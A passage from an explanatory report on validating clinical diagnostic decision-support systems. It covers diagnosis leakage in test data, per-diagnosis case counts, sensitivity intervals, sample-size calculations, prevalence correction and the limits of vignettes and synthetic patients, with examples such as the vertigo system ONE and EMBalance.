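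Masking can itself give a clue to the diagnosis. A report on a patient with pancreatitis still described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", which suggests that the masking removed only the name of the patient's own disease. If so, a language model could infer from a gap where a diagnosis belongs that the report had named the correct disease, and could rule out any disease still named. Masking every disease name in the test would avoid this but would also hide some legitimate findings.

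Information recorded after the moment of decision can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. In one of its four confident errors, Decision2Care received a scan taken the day after the patient's gallbladder operation. It diagnosed the bleeding described in the scan report, but the reference diagnosis was the gallbladder inflammation that had led to the operation.

### Checks before scoring

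The validator should begin by choosing the moment when the system would give its answer, and remove everything the doctor could not yet see. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, stress the difference between when staff took a sample, when the laboratory had the result, and when the doctor could see it, which is the time that counts. They also warn against using the final value in a database in place of what the record showed at the time, since someone may have corrected it.

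Many old records lack such times. Some databases mark whether a condition was present on admission, including the records of 1.94 million admissions to 14 Chinese hospitals that *LeakBench* uses. MIMIC has no such marker, so for MIMIC the benchmark accepts the earliest laboratory values from 6 hours before admission to 24 hours after it, and treats the last laboratory values, the length of stay and procedures as leaks. Validating ONE for use by general practitioners would have to exclude hospital test results, which they wouldn't have.

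A second check measures how well the pattern of blanks alone predicts the diagnosis. The validator replaces every value with 1 and every blank with 0, trains a model on the training patients, and tests it on the rest. A model with no useful information can do no better than always giving the most common diagnosis, which would be right for 34.0% of patients in the Helsinki set. The alcohol rule (schwannoma if the field is blank, Menière's disease otherwise) raises this to 41.6%. That figure is slightly too high because the rule comes from the same patients, but the rule uses only one field, and a model using all 94 could probably do better.

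The validator can then test fields one at a time to find the responsible ones. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score built on about 500,000 people in the UK Biobank study, did this for 37 predictors. For each one, the researchers estimated how strongly a missing value was associated with later dementia, before and after adjusting for age, sex, education, recruitment year, assessment centre and other factors. They also corrected for the number of tests. If an association disappears after adjusting for year and centre, it probably comes from changes in the forms, not from the patients.

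Everything estimated during data preparation has to come from the training patients. If the validator fills blanks with typical values, these should come from the training group as a whole and never depend on the test patient's diagnosis. In cross-validation, the validator has to repeat the filling for every round. The validator can easily check for mistakes by deleting the test patients' reference diagnoses, running the preparation again, and comparing the two versions of the test set. If any input cell changes, or the software can't run, the preparation uses the diagnoses. This check would have caught the problem in the Helsinki data.

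In text, the validator can search for the diagnosis, its synonyms, abbreviations and codes, and phrases such as "diagnosed with". *Note2Narr* searched narratives that software had written from counsellors' notes on 224 students. A search for label codes and the exact wording of the labels found nothing, but a looser search found the correct disease and severity close together in the records of 14 students, and diagnostic phrases in those of 47 (21%). The researchers then masked these cues and reran the models with the same data split and settings, so that any drop in accuracy would come from the missing words.

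A word search produces false alarms too. One Decision2Care patient had a blood clot in the lung, but the history mentioned gallbladder inflammation as the reason for a recent operation. The inflammation was a past illness and should stay in the record. Searches also miss indirect cues. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) notes that some of these cues remain after filtering notes by time, dropping discharge summaries and deleting outcome terms, since a note may describe a decision before anyone formally makes it. A clinician should therefore read a sample of the trimmed records and try to guess what the writer already suspected.

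### Recording patterns that will exist in use

Some researchers reply that missing values are a legitimate source of information. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study on predicting bloodstream infections, included markers for missing values as predictors because the absence of a test often reflects a clinical decision. Such decisions can carry substantial information. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

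A system may use a pattern that reveals the diagnosis if the pattern will be there when the system gives its answer. A program that helps a specialist rank diagnoses after the tests are back may use the fact that a colleague ordered a particular scan. A program meant to raise the first suspicion of a disease may not use that fact, because the scan would be ordered after the program gave its advice.

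An early version of a widely used American program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had a c statistic of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An updated version did much better, with 0.82 to 0.92 before a similar restriction and 0.80 to 0.90 after it. Yang and colleagues caution that such a restriction also changes which patients remain in the analysis, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the program's performance depended on the doctors' actions.

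The pattern also has to hold at other hospitals and after the system is in use. The blanks for alcohol use in the Helsinki set would not meet this requirement if they come from an old form. Even if doctors at another hospital choose tests as those in Helsinki did, they may order different ones once the software makes suggestions.

A developer can also remove the signal. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses a separately trained model to fill in missing laboratory values, so that the model predicting diagnoses cannot use which tests doctors ordered. This makes the system less dependent on local test-ordering habits but may reduce its accuracy where those habits are stable.

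If it is unclear whether a pattern will persist, the validator should report accuracy with and without it. If the difference is small, it hardly matters whether the pattern persists. If it is large, the higher figure applies only to clinics that record patients in the same way. The surest way to find out whether a clinic does is to run the system on its live records before deployment, without showing doctors the output.

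## Counting the test cases for each diagnosis

A test set can have complete histories and no leaks and still reveal nothing about some of the diagnoses a system can give. Sensitivity for a disease comes only from patients who have it, so the validator should count the cases of each diagnosis before scoring anything. Varpa gives these counts for ONE's two sets:

| Diagnosis | Helsinki set | Tampere set |
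|---|---|---|
| Menière's disease | 350 (34.0%) | 128 (50.6%) |
| Benign positional vertigo | 173 (16.8%) | 80 (31.6%) |
| Vestibular neuritis | 157 (15.2%) | 20 (7.9%) |
| Vestibular schwannoma | 131 (12.7%) | 0 |
| Traumatic vertigo | 73 (7.1%) | 0 |
| Vestibulopathy | 55 (5.3%) | 25 (9.9%) |
| Sudden deafness | 47 (4.6%) | 0 |
| Central lesion (damage in the brain) | 24 (2.3%) | 0 |
| Benign recurrent vertigo | 20 (1.9%) | 0 |
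| Total | 1,030 | 253 |

Five of the nine diagnoses, including the tumour, schwannoma, have no cases in the Tampere set. A version of ONE that could never recognize a schwannoma would score no lower on these patients.

A diagnosis that is absent from the test set can still cause errors. None of the patients in one Tampere test had a schwannoma. When the team set all of ONE's weights for schwannoma to 1 and left the other diseases' weights unchanged, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 45.6% to 42.5%, probably because ONE suggested schwannoma more often for patients with other conditions. A test set can therefore show false alarms for an absent diagnosis, but not whether the system would find a real case.

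### How diagnoses disappear

The simplest reason is rarity. If a share *p* of patients has a disease, the chance that a random sample of *n* patients includes none of them is

$$P(\text{no case})=(1-p)^n$$

For a disease that affects 1 in 500 vertigo patients, the chance of finding no case among 1,030 patients is 0.998^1030, or about 13%. Among 253 patients it is about 60%. Even the larger sample would contain about two cases on average.

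The same formula shows how common a disease could be even if nobody in the sample has it. Setting the chance of finding no case to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no case among 1,030 patients, the disease could still affect up to about 0.3% of patients, or 1 in 340. A clinic that sees 5,000 vertigo patients a year could have up to 15 with a disease that the test set lacks.

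The rule works only if the sample includes every patient who came, and the Tampere set does not. The team gathered 310 cases and left out diagnoses with too few patients to test. That removed 57 people, some of whom may have had one of the five missing diseases. *Prioritising Data Quality Governance for AI in Prostate Cancer* describes a similar exclusion in a 2026 study of a model meant to sort cancers into low, intermediate and high risk. The researchers had to drop the low-risk class from one of their data splits because it had too few cases. They estimate that restoring it would take 700 to 1,100 patients, since they want at least 110 low-risk cases to build the model and only 10–15% of patients are low-risk.

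Referral removes easy cases, mainly of benign positional vertigo and vestibular neuritis. Sensitivity for these two diseases, measured on the harder cases that reach a hospital, could therefore be lower than it would be in general practice.

Researchers also exclude patients without a definite diagnosis, because there is no reference diagnosis to score against. In the early Finnish round, this removed 295 of 1,167 people, about a quarter. In a later comparison of ONE with six physicians, the researchers excluded 10 of 33 people because even experienced specialists could not confirm the patients' diagnoses. A system in a clinic will still make suggestions for such patients, and neither test set can show whether those suggestions are good.

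Recruitment can also inflate the count for a diagnosis. Half of the Tampere patients have Menière's disease, which Varpa attributes partly to the team's work with the Finnish Menière Federation on a peer-support project during data collection.

### What overall accuracy hides

The four smallest Helsinki classes together have 146 patients. A system that missed all of them and got everyone else right would have an overall accuracy of 884 of 1,030, or 85.8%. Its average sensitivity, which counts each diagnosis equally, would be five ninths, or 56%.

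Real results show the same pattern. This table gives the sensitivity of three methods in cross-validation on the Helsinki set. The last column is the method with the highest accuracy in the dissertation, which ran on data whose blanks Varpa had filled with the help of the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis (patients) | ONE | Five most similar patients | Best method, filled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menière's disease (350) | 80.7% | 95.9% | 93.1% |
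| Benign positional vertigo (173) | 27.4% | 64.9% | 79.0% |
| Vestibular neuritis (157) | 61.8% | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Vestibular schwannoma (131) | 63.4% | 75.6% | 95.0% |
| Traumatic vertigo (73) | 66.2% | 79.0% | 96.2% |
| Vestibulopathy (55) | 37.0% | 26.1% | 14.0% |
| Sudden deafness (47) | 66.0% | 51.8% | 94.3% |
| Central lesion (24) | 37.5% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Benign recurrent vertigo (20) | 10.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
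| **Overall accuracy** | 60.2% | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| **Average sensitivity** | 50.0% | 54.0% | 62.9% |

ONE is 15 percentage points behind the second method in overall accuracy, but only four points behind in average sensitivity. It does better on the four smallest classes, including central lesions, where a missed diagnosis may do the most harm. The method with 82.4% accuracy found about one central lesion in 50. It did badly on the three classes that have few blanks in the fields examined earlier, which fits the idea that filled-in values helped it with the others.

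Varpa also reports the median sensitivity, which is 88.2% for the best method. With nine diagnoses, the median is the fifth-highest value, so it would stay the same even if the four lowest all fell to zero. The average is more informative, but only the separate figures for each diagnosis show which diseases the system misses.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Differential Diagnosis of Vertigo and Dizziness* reports that two common types of neural network had the same weakness on ONE's data, recognizing the large classes but failing to detect the smaller ones.

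Leaving out difficult diagnoses also makes a system look better at the remaining ones. With weights learned from the data, ONE correctly diagnosed 74.6% of 951 Helsinki patients when the test covered seven diagnoses. Including vestibulopathy and central lesion added only 79 patients, but accuracy fell to 62.4%. If ONE had missed all 79 and done as well as before on everyone else, accuracy would have been 68.9%. The rest of the drop came from new mistakes on the original patients. For example, sensitivity for benign positional vertigo fell from 55.6% to 31.4% because ONE had two more diagnoses with similar symptoms to choose from.

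### The Tampere test

A small test set dominated by one diagnosis can be misleading, as the Tampere results show. One test compared five versions of ONE on 228 patients across three diagnoses. The best version's first suggestion was right for 122 patients (53.5%), but always answering "Menière's disease" would have been right for 128 (56.1%).

ONE did slightly more than guess the most common disease. It found 107 of 128 patients with Menière's disease, 10 of 80 with benign positional vertigo and 5 of 20 with vestibular neuritis. Its average sensitivity across the three diseases was 40%, compared with 33% for always giving the same answer.

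Counting a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first three suggestions raised the result to 79.8%. But the test set had only three diagnoses, so a program that listed all three for every patient would have scored 100%.

A second test included vestibulopathy and compared ONE with other methods. The best of them, a vote among the five most similar patients, was right for 129 of 253 patients (51.0%), compared with 128 for always answering "Menière's disease".

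The counts also help explain why accuracy fell between Helsinki and Tampere. Overall accuracy is the average of the sensitivities, weighted by how many patients have each diagnosis:

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{n}\,s_c$$

Here *n*ᶜ is the number of patients with diagnosis *c*, and *s*ᶜ is the sensitivity for it. Putting the Helsinki sensitivities and the Tampere patient numbers into this formula gives the accuracy expected if only the mix of diagnoses had changed. ONE's accuracy would have fallen from 60.2% to 58.0%, and the five-patient vote's would have risen from 75.0% to 78.0%. Their actual accuracies in Tampere were 45.5% and 51.0%, so the change in mix explains little of ONE's drop and none of the vote's. Both methods were worse at recognizing the same diseases in Tampere, above all benign positional vertigo, where sensitivity fell from 27.4% to 1.3% for ONE and from 64.9%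 to 16.3% for the vote.

### How many cases a sensitivity needs

With few cases, an exact confidence interval is safest because it is calculated directly from the probability of each possible count. Wilson's formula, used earlier for 4 of 5 and 40 of 50, is an approximation and usually gives a narrower interval.

Suppose a system finds all five patients with a disease. If its true sensitivity is *s*, the chance of this is *s*⁵. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value of *s* at which that chance is 2.5%:

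$$s^5=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=0.025^{1/5}\approx 0.48$$

A perfect result on five patients is therefore compatible with a system that misses half of all cases. This table gives the exact intervals for larger numbers:

| Cases of the disease | Interval if the system finds all of them | Interval if it finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48–100% | 28–99% |
| 10 | 69–100% | 44–97% |
| 20 | 83–100% | 56–94% |
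| 50 | 93–100% | 66–90% |
| 100 | 96–100% | 71–87% |

To support a claim that its sensitivity is above 95%, a system has to find at least 59 cases without a miss. If the true sensitivity were exactly 95%, the chance of finding all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, which is below the usual 5% limit. With 58 cases it would be 5.1%. This is a one-sided test, which only considers whether the sensitivity might be too low. The lower end of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval reaches 95% only after 72 cases without a miss. If the system misses one case, the one-sided test requires 93 cases in total.

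Only five of the nine Helsinki diagnoses have 59 cases or more, and only two in the Tampere set do. For the others, even a perfect system could not have established that its sensitivity was above 95%. Varpa repeated the cross-validation ten times in some studies, which reduces the influence of how the patients happened to be split, but the result for benign recurrent vertigo still depends on the same 20 people.

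### A trial with few cases of serious disease

Small numbers are also a problem in better-designed studies. *Diagnostic accuracy and usability of the EMBalance decision support system* (Bamiou, Kikidis and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial in the United Kingdom, Germany, Greece and Belgium. Non-specialist doctors assessed patients with dizziness or vertigo, with or without the system's help. EMBalance guided the doctor through the history and a physical examination, with instruction videos, and then listed possible diagnoses as high, medium or low probability. The doctor could accept or ignore these suggestions.

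A specialist then examined each patient and made the reference diagnosis without knowing whether the doctor had used EMBalance. In this respect, the reference is more independent than ONE's, which is based partly on the same questionnaire answers that ONE receives.

Of 200 patients, 194 completed the study. Doctors who used EMBalance agreed with the specialist on 54 of 100 patients (54%), and those without it agreed on 39 of 94 (41.5%). The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.35, with an interval from 0.76 to 2.42, but its counts give about 1.66, with an interval of roughly 0.94 to 2.92. Both intervals include 1 (no difference), so the difference could be due to chance.

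The results for single diagnoses are much less certain. These are the sensitivities for four of the seven categories, with exact intervals calculated from the published counts:

| Diagnosis | Doctors with EMBalance | Doctors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign positional vertigo | 19 of 26 (52–88%) | 14 of 24 (37–78%) |
| Vestibular migraine | 8 of 27 (14–50%) | 6 of 17 (14–62%) |
| Menière's disease | 5 of 5 (48–100%) | 2 of 6 (4–78%) |
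| Brainstem or cerebellar lesion | 5 of 6 (36–100%) | 5 of 10 (19–81%) |

Bamiou and colleagues point to the high sensitivity for brainstem and cerebellar lesions, which can be life-threatening. But the sensitivity with EMBalance was measured in six patients, and one more missed case would have lowered it from 83% to 67%. The intervals for the two groups overlap so much that the trial cannot show whether the system helped doctors find these lesions.

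A system can also achieve high sensitivity by suggesting a disease often. The researchers also scored EMBalance's high- and medium-probability suggestions, whether or not the doctor accepted them. EMBalance suggested a brainstem or cerebellar lesion 41 times and was right six times. Across all seven categories, 67 of its 183 suggestions were right, a positive predictive value of 37%, although the paper reports 80.7%. For a dangerous disease, many false alarms may be acceptable, but doctors would have to follow them up with examinations or scans.

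The trial gives a rough idea of how many patients it would take to get a firmer result. Specialists found brainstem or cerebellar lesions in 16 of the 194 patients. At that rate, the group using EMBalance would need about 715 patients to include 59 with such a lesion, and the comparison group would need the same number.

The case mix also differed greatly from that of the Finnish sets. Specialists diagnosed Menière's disease in only 11 of the 194 patients, compared with half of the Tampere set. They diagnosed vestibular migraine in 44, and neither Finnish set has a class for it. A diagnosis that is common in the clinic can therefore be missing from a test set because nobody included it as a class.

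### A questionnaire for rare muscle and nerve diseases

Rare diseases don't always have the lowest sensitivity. Grigull, Lechner and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic support for selected neuromuscular diseases using answer-pattern recognition*, built a 46-question form from interviews with 16 patients about what they had noticed before their diagnosis. One question, for example, asks whether walking uphill is particularly hard. Several classification methods then voted on the diagnosis. The team used 210 completed questionnaires for cross-validation and tested the finished system on 64 new patients:

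| Group | Questionnaires | Sensitivity in cross-validation | New patients identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscular dystrophy or myotonia | 50 | 96% | 10 of 10 |
| Pompe disease | 43 | 93% | 1 of 2 |
| No neuromuscular disease | 36 | 97% | none tested |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 27 | 81% | 17 of 17 |
| Polyneuropathy | 22 | 86% | 18 of 23 |
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 16 | 69% | 4 of 4 |
| Other neuromuscular diseases | 16 | 81% | 7 of 8 |

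Sensitivity was generally lower for groups with fewer questionnaires. Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disease, is rare, but it had 43 questionnaires and a sensitivity of 93%, so the number of cases the system can learn from seems to matter more than how common the disease is. Sensitivity may also differ because some diseases are harder to tell apart. The estimates for small groups are uncertain. For example, sensitivity for spinal muscular atrophy was 69% (11 of 16 patients), with an exact interval of 41% to 89%.

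In the test on new patients, the system got 57 of 64 diagnoses right (89%), about the same as in cross-validation. This overall accuracy doesn't show how well the system recognizes each disease, because 40 of the 64 patients had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis or polyneuropathy. Only two had Pompe disease, which can take more than 20 years to diagnose, and the system missed one of them. With one correct diagnosis out of two, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on Pompe disease is 1% to 99%.

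The new patients also included nobody without a neuromuscular disease, so the test could not show how often the system would give false alarms. Most of the people a general practitioner sees would not have such a disease. Grigull and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the system is not yet ready for clinical use.

### Current guidance on sample size

For a long time, researchers relied on a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to check calibration in detail. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call these rules a starting point and recommend calculating the required sample size for each model and setting.

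Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID will get worse. They first simulated 100 validations of 100 patients each, using a model whose predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0–5%, the observed risk still ranged from 0% to about 30% across the simulations. They then calculated that a validation needs 347 patients to estimate the c statistic with an interval 0.1 wide. To estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, it needs 949 patients, of whom 408 get worse. The study should use the larger number, and if 5% of patients will probably lack an outcome or a prediction, it should recruit 999.

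These calculations are for models that predict a risk. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, add formulas for systems whose answer is a yes or a no. To estimate a sensitivity *s* with a standard error *SE*, the number of patients is

$$N=\frac{s(1-s)}{SE^2\times\varphi}$$

where *φ* is the share of patients with the disease. They suggest a 95% interval no more than 0.1 wide, which means a standard error of about 0.0255. If the expected sensitivity is 80%, the validation needs about 246 cases of the disease. In the Helsinki set, only Menière's disease has that many. At the Helsinki proportions, the total number of patients would be:

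| Diagnosis | Share of patients | Patients needed for 246 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Menière's disease | 34.0% | about 720 |
| Vestibular schwannoma | 12.7% | about 1,930 |
| Benign recurrent vertigo | 1.9% | about 12,700 |

A system with nine diagnoses needs this calculation for each one, and the rarest determines the total number of cases. The validator can avoid collecting thousands of patients with common diseases by finding extra cases of the rare ones.

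The formula is less useful when the expected sensitivity is close to 100%. At exactly 100%, its numerator is zero, so it gives a sample size of zero. The exact calculation, which gives 59 or 72 successes, is better in this range.

Validating a risk model also takes more patients when the outcome is rarer. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a 2025 paper on surgery for ovarian cancer, estimates that validating a future model would take 416 patients for complications that affect half of patients, 1,538 for complications that affect 20%, and 18,839 for death, which affects 2%.

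These numbers don't depend on the type of system. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* explains that a model's complexity is irrelevant because validation tests a finished model and doesn't estimate its parameters. A large language model therefore needs as many test cases as a short checklist with the same expected performance. The paper also proposes a newer way to choose the sample size, based on the precision expected from a given number of patients.

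Many validation studies are still too small, according to *powerROC* (2025), which presents a web tool for calculating sample size. It notes that the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI now requires researchers to justify the size of their study.

People who work with stored records often can't choose how many patients they have. Riley and colleagues suggest that they instead calculate how wide the intervals will be before spending money on the data. For the 20 Helsinki patients with benign recurrent vertigo, a sensitivity of 80% would have an interval 38 points wide, almost four times the suggested maximum. The validator should also decide at this stage which diagnoses have too few cases to test. Someone who decides after seeing the results may be tempted to drop a disease because the system did badly on it.

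## Finding cases for rare and missing diagnoses

The case counts often show that a test set has too few patients with some diagnoses, or none, as with schwannoma in Tampere. Validators can look for extra cases in several places, and a good result on each kind supports a different claim:

| Source of cases | Main weakness | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Longer collection at one hospital | Slow, and forms change over the years | The system recognizes the disease in that hospital's patients |
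| Pooled hospitals and registries | Each site records differently | It recognizes the disease at sites like these |
| Deliberate oversampling | The disease is far too common in the test set | Its sensitivity, if the added cases are ordinary ones |
| Published case reports | Unusual patients, and a model may have read the reports | It can solve well-documented cases |
| Written vignettes | Tidy descriptions with little missing | It knows the usual picture of the disease |
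| Generated patients | They contain only what the generator contains | It agrees with the generator's rules |

### Longer collection and pooled hospitals

Waiting for more patients changes the test set least, but it is slow. The Helsinki set took more than ten years to reach 20 patients with benign recurrent vertigo. At that rate, collecting the 59 cases needed to support a sensitivity above 95% would take about 30 years.

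Collecting cases from a large specialist hospital is faster but still yields few cases of each disease. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which combines a language model with web searches, a bank of past cases and other diagnostic tools. For one test set, the team started with 42,248 patients seen at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai between 2014 and 2025, of whom 14,098 had a rare-disease diagnosis. They removed 8,278 of these 14,098 (59%) because software could not extract usable findings from their notes. The most recent 975 of the remaining 5,820 patients became the test set, which covers 314 diseases, or about three patients for each.

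The 59% matters because a clinic can't turn away patients with poor notes. The result on the remaining patients applies only to people whose records are as good as theirs.

Pooling datasets adds patients faster. Zhao and colleagues combined nine datasets from Asia, Europe and North America, with 6,563 cases and 3,134 diseases. That is only about two cases per disease, so the results describe rare diseases as a group. The team reports that DeepRare ranked the right disease first more than 80% of the time for 31.8% of the diseases with ten cases or fewer. For a disease with one to five cases, this means that DeepRare got every case right, which is weak evidence about the next patient.

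Each pooled site should supply patients both with and without the disease, so that differences between the sites' forms don't give the diagnosis away.

### Correcting an enriched sample

An enriched sample is a test set in which rare diagnoses are deliberately more common than in practice. It gives a usable number of cases without thousands of extra patients, but it distorts the positive predictive value (PPV). If *s* is the sensitivity, *q* the specificity and *p* the share of patients in the clinic who have the disease, the corrected value is

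$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-q)(1-p)}$$

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

| | With the disease | Found | Without the disease | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half test set | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 50 | 94% |
| Clinic, 1 in 1,000 has the disease | 100 | 80 | 99,900 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

Both rows describe the same system. Nearly every alarm is correct in the test set, compared with about one in 63 in the clinic.

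At such a low prevalence, the share of alarms that are right depends almost entirely on the specificity. For half of them to be right, the system could raise only 80 false alarms among the 99,900 patients without the disease, a specificity of 99.92%. By the rule of three, showing that specificity would take about 3,750 patients without the disease and no false alarms among them. An enriched sample therefore needs many patients without the rare disease as well as extra cases of it. *RareLens* (2026) uses 42,836 cases of rare diseases and includes 114,689 cases of other diseases to estimate false alarms.

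Published results can be corrected for prevalence in the same way. Zhao and colleagues tested an add-on to DeepRare that separates rare diseases from common ones, using 1,227 patients with a rare disease and 4,825 with a common disease or none. Its sensitivity was 86.5% and its PPV was 84%, which implies about 201 false alarms and a specificity of 95.8%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 70% if one patient in ten had a rare disease and 17% if one in 100 did.

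### When sensitivity carries over

The correction adjusts only for how common the disease is. It assumes the system would find the same share of cases in the clinic as in the test set, which is true only if the added cases resemble the ones the clinic sees. When they don't, for example because the test set has more severe or more typical cases, the resulting error is called spectrum bias.

Suppose a system finds 90% of typical cases of a disease and 40% of atypical ones. A specialist register supplies 80 typical and 20 atypical cases, and the system finds 72 + 8 = 80 of them. In general practice only 30 of every 100 cases are typical, so the system finds 27 + 28 = 55. Correcting for prevalence would not reveal this lower sensitivity, because the formula would still use the register's 80%.

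The bias can also run the other way, as it may have with the difficult cases that reached the Finnish hospitals.

Specificity has the same problem because it depends on which other diseases the patients without the target disease have. Suppose that, among patients without a schwannoma, a system wrongly suggests one for 20% of those with sudden deafness and 2% of the rest. If half of these patients in an enriched test set have sudden deafness, the false-alarm rate is 11%. In a clinic where 5% of them do, it is 2.9%. A validator who has oversampled several diseases should therefore calculate the false-alarm rate separately for each of the other diseases, then average the rates, weighted by the clinic's proportions.

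The best protection against selection bias is to include every case of the rare disease from a given period instead of choosing good examples. The validator should also record how severe each case was and how long the symptoms had lasted, and compare these with cases from the clinic where the system will run. If the two groups differ, the validator should report sensitivity separately for mild and severe cases.

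### Written vignettes and real patients

Vignettes are short written cases, often from textbooks. A Swiss test shows how much they can flatter a system. Marcin, Lüthi and colleagues, in *Is language an issue?*, tested the German version of ISABEL, commercial software that turns a patient's main symptoms into a list of possible diagnoses, 38 on average. They used 50 cases from a textbook of emergency medicine and 50 real patients from the emergency department of the university hospital in Bern. This is how often the list included the right diagnosis:

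| Position in the list | Textbook cases | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 44 of 50 (88%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| First 20 | 42 (84%) | 29 (58%) |
| First 10 | 38 (76%) | 23 (46%) |
| First 3 | 27 (54%) | 10 (20%) |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. They also matter more, since few doctors in an emergency department will read 38 suggestions.

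The real patients were easier to diagnose than average because the team had excluded people with missing information in their history and kept only those whose emergency diagnosis the hospital later confirmed. The team separately tested ISABEL on 19 patients whose emergency diagnosis had turned out to be wrong. It listed the right diagnosis for nine of them (47%), and placed it among the first five for four. Doctors would most want help with patients like these, and a set of textbook cases has no equivalent group.

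Some of the gap may come from the records rather than the patients. Marcin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 594 emergency patients in which ISABEL listed the right diagnosis for 95%, and suggest that stricter data collection may explain the higher figure. The wording of the symptoms also matters. ISABEL's version for patients, which accepts everyday language, listed the right diagnosis among its first three for 27% of textbook cases and 22% of real patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For both versions, the investigators knew the diagnosis when they chose the symptoms to enter, which may have helped the software.

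The source of the cases can even change which of two systems appears to perform better. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues, 2022) compared IsabelHealth, from the same company, with a system called Memem7. The cases came from a platform through which doctors in Afghanistan consult pathologists abroad, a German-language forum for doctors called Coliquio, and case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

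| Source | Cases with a reference diagnosis | Memem7 found it | IsabelHealth found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan platform | 74 of 105 | 54% | 30% |
| Coliquio forum | 46 of 124 | 33% | 74% |
| NEJM reports | 50 of 50 | 56% | 68% |
| All | 170 of 279 | 49% | 53% |

The two look about equal overall, but each was clearly better on one source. An evaluator who used only the NEJM reports would have found no significant difference. The Afghan cases consist largely of tissue descriptions, such as a fibrous cyst wall, which may suit Memem7 better. Two of the paper's authors developed Memem7, and one of them was also one of the pathologists who made the Afghan reference diagnoses, so someone else needs to repeat the Afghan result.

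The middle column shows another problem with informal sources. On the forum, the reference diagnosis was the one most doctors in the discussion favoured, but in 78 of the 124 cases they reached no majority. Excluding these leaves out the cases on which doctors disagree most.

Some vignettes are hard. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.*, and the models diagnosed between 16% and 39% of them correctly. The scriptwriters made these cases difficult enough to last an episode, so the low scores are as poor a guide to performance on ordinary patients as high scores on textbook cases are.

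### Patients generated from rules

Software can generate as many patients as a validator wants, including patients with diseases that no hospital nearby has seen. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, built a set of about 1.3 million patients with 49 diseases that cause coughs, sore throats or breathing problems. They worked from a knowledge base that doctors had compiled from more than 20,000 papers:

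1. They drew each patient's age and sex from census data for New York State, and gave a quarter of the patients a recent trip abroad.
2. They drew a disease according to its yearly rate in the knowledge base, but raised any rate below 10% to 10% and cut any rate above 100% to 100%.
3. They drew the symptoms and past illnesses one at a time, according to how common each is in that disease. Apart from a few linked questions, one symptom had no influence on another.
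4. They gave all the answers to a rule-based diagnostic program, built from the same knowledge base, which produced a list of possible diagnoses.
5. They discarded the patient if the list did not include the disease drawn in step 2, or if the program was still asking questions after 30 turns.

The second step distorts the proportions of diseases in the set, so they do not show how common each disease is in a clinic. It multiplies by 1,000 the rate of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 each year. The third step makes diagnosis too easy because each symptom in a generated patient counts as new evidence. In real patients, symptoms such as fever and chills tend to occur together, so the second adds little once the first is known. The last step removes the patients the rules could not handle, who are the ones a validation most needs.

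Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two existing models on this set. When trained to name the patient's disease, the models were right for 99.2% and 97.2% of the test patients, far above any result in this section's tests on real people. The team warns against deploying a model trained on the set without rigorous evaluation.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records*, Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2024) built a synthetic dataset for anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells. They wrote a decision tree based on medical guidelines, whose seven possible results are six kinds of anaemia and no anaemia. For each result they generated 10,000 patients, drawing the laboratory values evenly from a range that fits that branch of the tree. Then they deleted 10% of the values in most fields at random. Patients whom the tree could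 no longer classify went into an eighth class, "inconclusive".

In this set the reference diagnosis is whatever the tree gives. If *T*(*x*) is the tree's result for a patient with values *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the system's answer, then

$$\text{accuracy}=P\big(f(x)=T(x)\big)$$

The formula doesn't use any patient's actual disease, so the score measures only how often the system agrees with the tree. A program that follows the same tree scored 100%, and a decision tree learned from the data scored 99.96%. The best of the team's own models, which choose one test at a time, scored 96.6%. If the guideline is wrong about some group of patients, a system that diagnoses them correctly will score lower than one that repeats the guideline's mistake.

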